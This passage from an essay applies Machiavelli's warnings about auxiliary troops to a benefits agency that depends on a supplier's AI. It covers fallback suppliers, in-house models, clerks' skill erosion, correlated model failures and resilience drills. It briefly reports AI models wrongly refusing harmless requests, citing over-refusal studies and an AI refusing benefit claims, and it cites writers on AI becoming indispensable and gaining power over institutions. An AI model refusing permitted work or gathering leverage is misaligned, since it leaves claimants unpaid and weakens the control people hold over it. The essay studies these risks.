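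His most famous example is weaker. Saul offered David his own armour and weapons for the fight with Goliath, but David tried them on and gave them back, preferring his sling and a knife. Machiavelli concludes that other people's arms fall off you, weigh you down or tie you up. But armour, unlike troops, doesn't take orders from its owner, so David's only trouble was that he could not fight well in it. In the biblical account, David then cuts off Goliath's head with Goliath's own sword, which served him well once Goliath could no longer take it back.

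### Militias and standing armies

Womersley's *John Trenchard and the Opposition to Standing Armies* (2016) follows a common reading that Machiavelli wanted an army of free citizens. The historian David Wootton disputes this in his reply, *Liberty Not Taxation Was Behind Opposition to the Standing Army* (Liberty Fund, 2016). Machiavelli's Florentine militia consisted of conscripted peasants, who were the city's subjects but not its citizens, and many Florentines feared that somebody would use it to overthrow the republic. In Wootton's view, Machiavelli cared mainly that Florence could control its troops. Machiavelli also wanted them to return to civilian life after their service, because professional soldiers develop interests of their own.

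Later republicans treated the ownership of arms as a question of citizens' freedom. In *The Machiavellian Moment*, Pocock says that James Harrington combined Machiavelli's theory of arms with English ideas about freehold land. People who lived off their own land needed no paymaster, so they could fight without becoming anybody's servants. Harrington did not expect a government to be able to keep a permanent army on taxes alone, and he likened trying to do so to robbing orchards.

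In 1697, at the end of a war with France, William III had at least 87,000 experienced soldiers and wanted to keep them. John Trenchard published a pamphlet against the plan. As Wootton explains, Trenchard noticed that Parliament had lost its main defence against a king who wanted to maintain an army, which was to refuse him money. Parliament still had the right to refuse taxes, but it could hardly use that right now that taxes were needed to pay the interest on the national debt. The benefits agency is in a similar position, since it can hardly use its right to end the contract.

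In his *Discourse of Government With relation to Militias* (1698), the Scottish politician Andrew Fletcher traced the problem back to around 1500, when landowners with a growing taste for luxury began to take money from their tenants instead of military service. Kings could then hire the soldiers that the landowners no longer led. Fletcher wanted young men to train in camps so that the people could defend themselves again.

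John Toland, another opponent of standing armies, wanted to arm only men of property, because he did not trust people who depended on others for a living to defend the existing order. "Servants", a term he applied to every employee, could train with weapons but would have to hand them in afterwards. By the middle of the eighteenth century most British people accepted a standing army, and Adam Smith thought it necessary and superior to a militia.

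### An AI as an auxiliary

The benefits AI resembles mercenaries in one respect, since the agency pays for it. In most other ways it is closer to an auxiliary.

| | Mercenaries | Auxiliaries | The benefits AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The state that uses them | The ruler who sends them | The agency, through a fee to the maker |
| Who has the final command? | A captain whom the state hired | The ruler who sends them | The maker |
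| How united are they? | Poorly | Completely | Closely, if its copies share the same training |
| What makes them dangerous? | They may run away | They fight well | It works well enough to replace the clerks |

Machiavelli's remark about valour helps most with the last row. If the AI had got one claim in ten wrong, the clerks would have had to redo 190,000 payments a month on top of their own 100,000. The present staff could not manage that many, so the agency could let the other clerks go only because the AI was good at its job.

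Some modern suppliers have behaved rather like auxiliaries, keeping control over how their help was used. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts how Elon Musk supplied Ukraine with Starlink, a satellite network, within days of Russia's invasion in 2022. Starlink became vital to Ukrainian battlefield communications, but months later Musk declined to maintain the service for a Ukrainian drone mission.

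In June 2026 the US government, rather than the owner, decided that two of Anthropic's models should be withdrawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company complied even though it thought the order was probably a misunderstanding. An auxiliary general would likewise obey his king's order to return, whatever he thought of the king's reasons or of the city he was leaving.

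The comparison is almost literal when an AI company's customer is an army. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic insisted on keeping some limits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Fortune (2026) that nobody would want the maker of a fighter jet to sell it to the Pentagon and then choose its missions. Machiavelli would have agreed, since he was advising the people who commanded armies. Citizens who fear their own government may mind less that someone outside it can refuse.

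Writers who apply Machiavelli to AI have drawn on other parts of his work. callmemapo, in *AI, the Shadow Prince*, compares AI to a minister who quietly takes over because the ruler can no longer govern without him, and points out that this doesn't require AI to be conscious. An article in the Cyprus Mail (2025) adapts the maxim that it is better to be feared than loved, suggesting that an AI system is better off being indispensable than admired. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, reasons similarly that if the best AI brings decisive economic and military power, a country must own such a system or be at the mercy of those who do. The passage on auxiliaries adds an explanation of why a well-behaved system would still be a problem, although AI differs from an army in important ways.

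### Where the comparison breaks down

Machiavelli expected borrowed troops to betray their hosts. He estimated that for every state that had done well with them, hundreds had suffered. His evidence comes from cases of greedy soldiers and ambitious commanders. The agency's benefits AI is not greedy, cowardly or ambitious, so the agency cannot use his estimate to judge how likely the AI is to stop providing its service.

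Machiavelli also has an argument that doesn't depend on bad motives. The English captain John Hawkwood served Florence without ever turning on it. Machiavelli says that because Hawkwood never won a great victory, nobody could know whether he was loyal, and that if he had won one, the Florentines "would have stood at his discretion". The first point is unfair to Hawkwood, who could hardly have proved his loyalty to Machiavelli's satisfaction. But the second would be true however loyal he was, and it applies to a benevolent AI for the same reason.

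Most AI is also unarmed. Cantacuzenus needed a way to expel the Turks, who could stay in Greece after the Greeks wanted them gone. The benefits AI cannot occupy anything, and the agency fears instead that it will leave. The agency therefore needs a way to keep the AI until the agency can manage without it.

Many institutions, unlike France, never had any capacity of their own to lose. A village clinic that uses AI to read X-rays at night may never have employed a radiologist. Machiavelli says that a wise prince would rather lose with his own forces than win with someone else's. That may suit a prince who cares about glory, but it would be terrible advice for the clinic's patients and for the benefits claimants, 1.8 million of whom would go unpaid in the first month without the AI.

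### The militia at Prato

Machiavelli's own militia is mixed evidence for his argument. It helped Florence recover Pisa in 1509. But in August 1512 a Spanish army sent to restore the Medici family to power attacked Prato, a town near Florence, and the militiamen defending it fled. The Spaniards sacked the town, the republic fell within days, and Machiavelli soon lost his post. The attackers came from the same army that the French had beaten at Ravenna in April, when it was fighting for the pope as an auxiliary force.

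Machiavelli's verdict on mercenaries is doubtful too. He admits that Venice and Florence had both expanded with the help of hired captains, and attributes this largely to luck. Historians such as Michael Mallett think he exaggerated the captains' faults. The captains' battles were bloodier than he claimed, and Venice got good service from many of them by offering long contracts. If so, the terms on which a state hired its soldiers may have mattered more than whether they were its own people.

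Trenchard feared that a standing army would let the king overpower Parliament, yet Britain kept both. Parliament voted on the army's funding every year, so even the commanders of a professional army could not easily ignore it. An agency might therefore get more protection from an enforceable contract with a good supplier than from a poor system of its own.

The history shows that troops' competence and loyalty do not determine who commands them, but it gives little support to the broader rule that a state's own forces are always better. The Spaniards at Prato were competent and presumably loyal, but to the King of Spain. Similarly, the benefits AI may serve claimants faithfully because its maker wants it to. The agency needs some capacity under its own control, and Prato is a reason to test that capacity before an emergency.

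A government might build an AI that answered only to ministers. It would then no longer depend on the AI's maker, and Machiavelli might well approve. But he also warned, in a passage that Huq (2021) quotes in *On the Origins of Republican Violence*, that a ruler who arms a large population can no longer handle it as he pleases. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that modern states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, while a state that lives on oil revenue has less reason to care what its citizens want. Ministers with an obedient AI would need neither the maker nor the clerks. Fletcher, who wanted ordinary people to be able to defend themselves, might have called such an AI a new kind of standing army.

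## Second suppliers, fallback capacity and retained human skill

Machiavelli's advice to rely on one's own arms leaves open how much of its own work an agency must be able to do. To escape domination, the agency needs enough fallback capacity to keep essential work going when the main system is unavailable, so that no one else can stop the payments. It may never have to use this capacity. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* makes a similar point about patients who rely on friends and relatives. Patients who know they could get support elsewhere are less beholden to the people who help them now, even if they never seek it.

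An unused fallback can satisfy the robustness requirement. If the agency could move all the work elsewhere within a day or two, claimants would still get their money even if the maker's directors stopped the service, so withdrawal would do them almost no harm. A legal duty to serve works differently, by making withdrawal expensive for the maker.

A partial fallback would reduce the number of missed payments, but whether it made any claimant secure would depend on how the agency allocated it. Suppose a standby supplier could make 1.2 million payments a month. If the AI stopped, the agency would miss 600,000 payments a month instead of 1.8 million, or 5.4 million over nine months instead of 16.2 million. If nobody knew beforehand who would miss out, every claimant would face a 3 in 10 chance each month and would still have some reason to be careful. If the agency published an order of priority,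 1.4 million claimants would be safe and the other 600,000 would be as exposed as before. Publishing the order seems better, at least if the people at the end of the list have savings.

### A second supplier

A second AI supplier can cover the widest range of claims, because its system can read documents and weigh evidence much as the main one does. It can also start quickly if it already holds the agency's records and has a tested connection to the banks. Suppose it could start in two days, while a supplier the agency has yet to choose would need nine months. If the second supplier charges 50 cents a month for each payment it stands ready to make, the agency pays $7.2 million a year.

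This kind of fallback decays without anyone noticing. The agency redesigns a form, or the supplier replaces its model, and instructions that worked last year now produce mistakes. Giving the second supplier a share of the real work every month would reveal most of these problems.

The supplier may also have sold the same capacity several times. If five agencies have each bought capacity for 1.2 million payments a month and the supplier can make only 2 million in total, any one agency could test its capacity successfully. If the main AI's maker closed down and all five agencies called on the supplier at once, each would get 400,000.

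Once the main AI is gone, the agency can't do without the standby supplier. Before any emergency, the contract therefore has to fix that supplier's price and its duty to continue service.

### Software and models the agency runs itself

The simplest fallback is a program that pays people the same amount as last month. Suppose 300,000 of the AI's claimants have circumstances that rarely change. The program could start within a day, though parliament might have to allow provisional payments. If 2 per cent of these claims change each month, about 50,000 of the payments would be wrong by the ninth month. The program also would not pay new claimants.

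For claims that need some judgement, the agency could run an openly available AI model on its own computers. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download a copy. The developer cannot switch that copy off, and a foreign government would find it hard to recall. Suppose the model could handle another 200,000 payments a month and the whole in-house system costs $15 million a year, mostly for computers and engineers.

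An in-house model gets out of date too. Benefit rules change, the computers age, and the engineers who understand the system leave for other jobs. If the agency replaces those engineers with a contractor, it may end up depending on the contractor.

### Trained people

If each clerk can make 500 payments a month, hiring 200 more would raise capacity from 200,000 payments a month to 300,000. At $60,000 each, the new clerks would cost $12 million a year.

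| Fallback | Payments a month | Time to start | Cost a year | What wears it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI supplier | 1.2 million | Two days | $7.2 million | Changes to models, forms and instructions |
| In-house software and model | 500,000 | One day | $15 million | New rules, ageing computers, departing engineers |
| 200 more clerks | 100,000 | At once | $12 million | Forgetting and staff turnover |
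| All three | 1.8 million | Two days | $34.2 million | |

Together the three would fill the gap. The clerks cost by far the most per payment covered, but they can also check the other two systems and notice when the main AI's work gets worse. Whether they can still do this after years of working beside an AI depends on how much skill they keep.

### How skill fades

Accountants at a Finnish IT company provide a close parallel to the agency's clerks. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company used a program for over a decade to calculate the falling value of its assets for its accounts and taxes. In 2015 it switched to a general system that left much of this work to the staff. One accountant had forgotten how to do it and another had never learned. They couldn't tell managers which features the new system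 needed, because they didn't know everything the old one had done. For two years nobody carried out one necessary step, an omission that came to light when the accountants noticed that the balance sheet didn't match.

The accountants recovered by studying the rules, copying the old program's forms and writing new manuals. They also bought advice from the old program's supplier, which a benefits agency might not be able to do if its AI's maker had stopped providing service. Only three of the people interviewed had worked with both systems, so the case is better evidence that such a recovery can happen than of how often it does. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later case study of an accounting company by the same group, warns that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills are fading.

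The best-known figures come from a study of 19 Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. The doctors' clinics had introduced an AI that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors did without AI, some before its introduction and some after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, as Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The doctors were experienced, with at least 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*.

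*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out critics' published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2 per cent after losing it, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the AI hadn't improved their results, so perhaps they never came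 to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Randomized experiments give firmer evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants got 57 per cent of the next three problems right, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked without AI throughout. The first experiment may have screened out more weak participants from the group without AI. In a second experiment that fixed this, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. Participants in the second experiment who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

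Ten or fifteen minutes of work on fractions cannot show the effect of ten years of processing claims, but the experiments suggest that how people use an AI matters. In *Borrowed or kept?*, a study of reasoning, people who had to commit to a position before consulting an AI did no worse afterwards than people who had never used one, while those told to adopt the AI's output did worse. The agency could therefore have its clerks decide a sample of claims every week before they see the AI's decision.

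Airlines already make pilots practise what machines normally do. European airline pilots must pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, where they deal with failures they may never meet in the air. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognizing that an instrument had failed. If clerks are similar, they may remember how to enter a payment long after they can no longer spot a claim that doesn't make sense.

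### When fallbacks fail together

Suppose the main AI and the second supplier are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01 per cent of the time (1 per cent of 1 per cent), or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's failures have a cause that stops both. These shared failures take up 0.1 per cent of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9 per cent for each supplier, coincide by chance about 0.008 per cent of the time. Both suppliers are then unavailable for about 0.11 per cent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, nearly 11 times as long as before. A third supplier with the same weakness would reduce this by less than an hour a year, because the shared cause would stop it too.

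Recent outages show how such causes arise. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world, including the British tax authority's website, for about 15 hours. The next month, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. An agency that used one as a standby for the other might have lost both.

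Two models from the same maker share even more. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 27 November 2026* (2026) records 16 minutes of errors affecting only one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.2. A customer could have switched to another Claude model. Its *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes in which errors rose across the company's models at once. Claimants would hardly notice delays this short, but a longer stoppage could also affect several models together.

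Models can also make the same mistakes while working normally. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen independently. A claimant whom one AI wrongly rejects may also get little help from a second.

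Comparing models two at a time can make a group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The result rests on only 17 such problems, so the true rate could be quite different.

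Evidence is mixed on whether a second model would refuse the same requests as the first. *FalseReject* (2025) tested models on harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 per cent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 per cent of those that Claude refused. If the 67 per cent figure held for benefits claims and the main AI wrongly refused 1,900 in a month, the standby would refuse nearly 1,300 of them again. But *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent, with large differences between providers. The agency can't know in advance how far its two models' refusals will overlap, so it has to test both on its own claims.

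A standby that refuses nothing would create another danger, because ministers could pass it any unlawful order that the main AI declined. The agency should therefore use the standby freely when the service stops, but send a refused task to a clerk or, if the refusal is about the law, to a tribunal.

The three kinds of fallback are more useful together because they have different weaknesses. An American export order could stop two American suppliers on the same day, but not the in-house model. A bad update to the benefit rules could cause errors in the AI systems and the simple program, and a clerk might be the first to notice.

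### What European financial firms have to do

Banks have faced a similar problem with their computer suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm hands an important function to a technology supplier, it must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace. It must then keep a written exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how it would move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business or harming its customers.

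The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period while the customer leaves. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch from main to spare systems.

DORA does not cover a benefits agency, but a government could apply the same rules to one. However, the act requires firms to test exit plans "sufficiently" without specifying what that involves, and a firm might think it enough for managers to talk through the plan. Such a discussion would probably not have revealed the skills the Finnish accountants had lost, because they didn't know what they had forgotten.

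### A drill that could fail

The agency would learn more by running without its main AI. A useful drill might go like this.

1. An outside auditor chooses three days in the year and tells only the few managers who need to know.
2. On the first morning, staff disconnect the main AI from live claims. Nobody may use its maker's systems or ask its maker for help.
3. The fallback makes all the payments due on those days, about 200,000.
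4. The main AI works through copies of the same claims without paying anyone, and auditors examine a random sample to see which decisions were right.
5. The agency publishes how long the switch took, how many payments were late and how many were wrong.

The drill has to run at full load, because a supplier that can make 5,000 payments may be unable to make 100,000. A three-day drill is too short to reveal exhausted clerks or a program that is months out of date, so one district should run on the fallback for several months every few years.

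Measuring the clerks' skill takes more care. Comparing their results with last year's would have the same fault as the Polish study, since the claims might have become harder. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling by comparing people's unaided decisions with those they would have made if they had never had an algorithm's help. The agency could approximate this by randomly assigning some new clerks to work without AI for their first year, then having all the new clerks decide the same claims unaided.

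Drills can hurt people. If the fallback got one payment in a hundred wrong, 2,000 claimants would receive the wrong amount. If each error does $100 of harm, the figure used earlier for a late payment, the total is $200,000. With another $1 million for staff and auditors, the drill would cost about 5 cents for each payment the agency makes in a year. The agency should correct mistakes the same day and consult the claimants' association before the drill, because its members bear the risk.

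If a bad result were published, the maker would also learn how strong its position was, but it probably has a fair idea already, while ministers and claimants may not. A good result would give officials grounds to ignore what the maker wants, as Lovett recommends.

### The objection that idle capacity is wasteful

Including the drill, the fallback would cost $35.4 million a year, about one and a half times what the agency pays for the AI. An official might reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay more than twice as much for the same service.

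On the earlier estimates, a sudden stop would cost claimants $1,620 million in late payments before the agency could switch. The fallback would prevent nearly all of this, so it would pay for itself if stops happened more often than about once in 46 years. If the only risk were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the AI would withhold its service, the fallback would save an expected $162,000 a year, and the official would be right on financial grounds. But the maker could also go bankrupt or change its plans, and a government could order it to stop. Nobody knows whether these risks together would cause a stop as often as once in 46 years.

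The agency could put much of the capacity it pays for to regular use, though running several systems would lose some efficiency. The extra clerks could handle 100,000 of the AI's payments a month to stay in practice, and the second supplier could earn part of its fee by doing real work. The agency could also save money by buying the cheapest protection first. The second supplier alone would cover two-thirds of the gap for about a fifth of the cost.

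A republican would want some of this protection even if it never saved any money. It costs about $18 a year for each claimant who is paid monthly, well below the $60 assumed earlier. The agency could ask claimants whether they would rather have the money.

Waiting for a crisis would probably be worse. Rost notes that reforms after the 2008 financial crisis changed less than many had hoped, partly because the imbalances of power that had made the system fragile also limited its reform. An agency that waited until its AI had stopped would have to build a fallback while bargaining to get the AI back.

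Smaller institutions may not be able to afford all this alone. A village clinic cannot keep a radiologist on call every night in case its AI fails. Thirty clinics could share one, as long as their AI systems didn't all fail on the same night.
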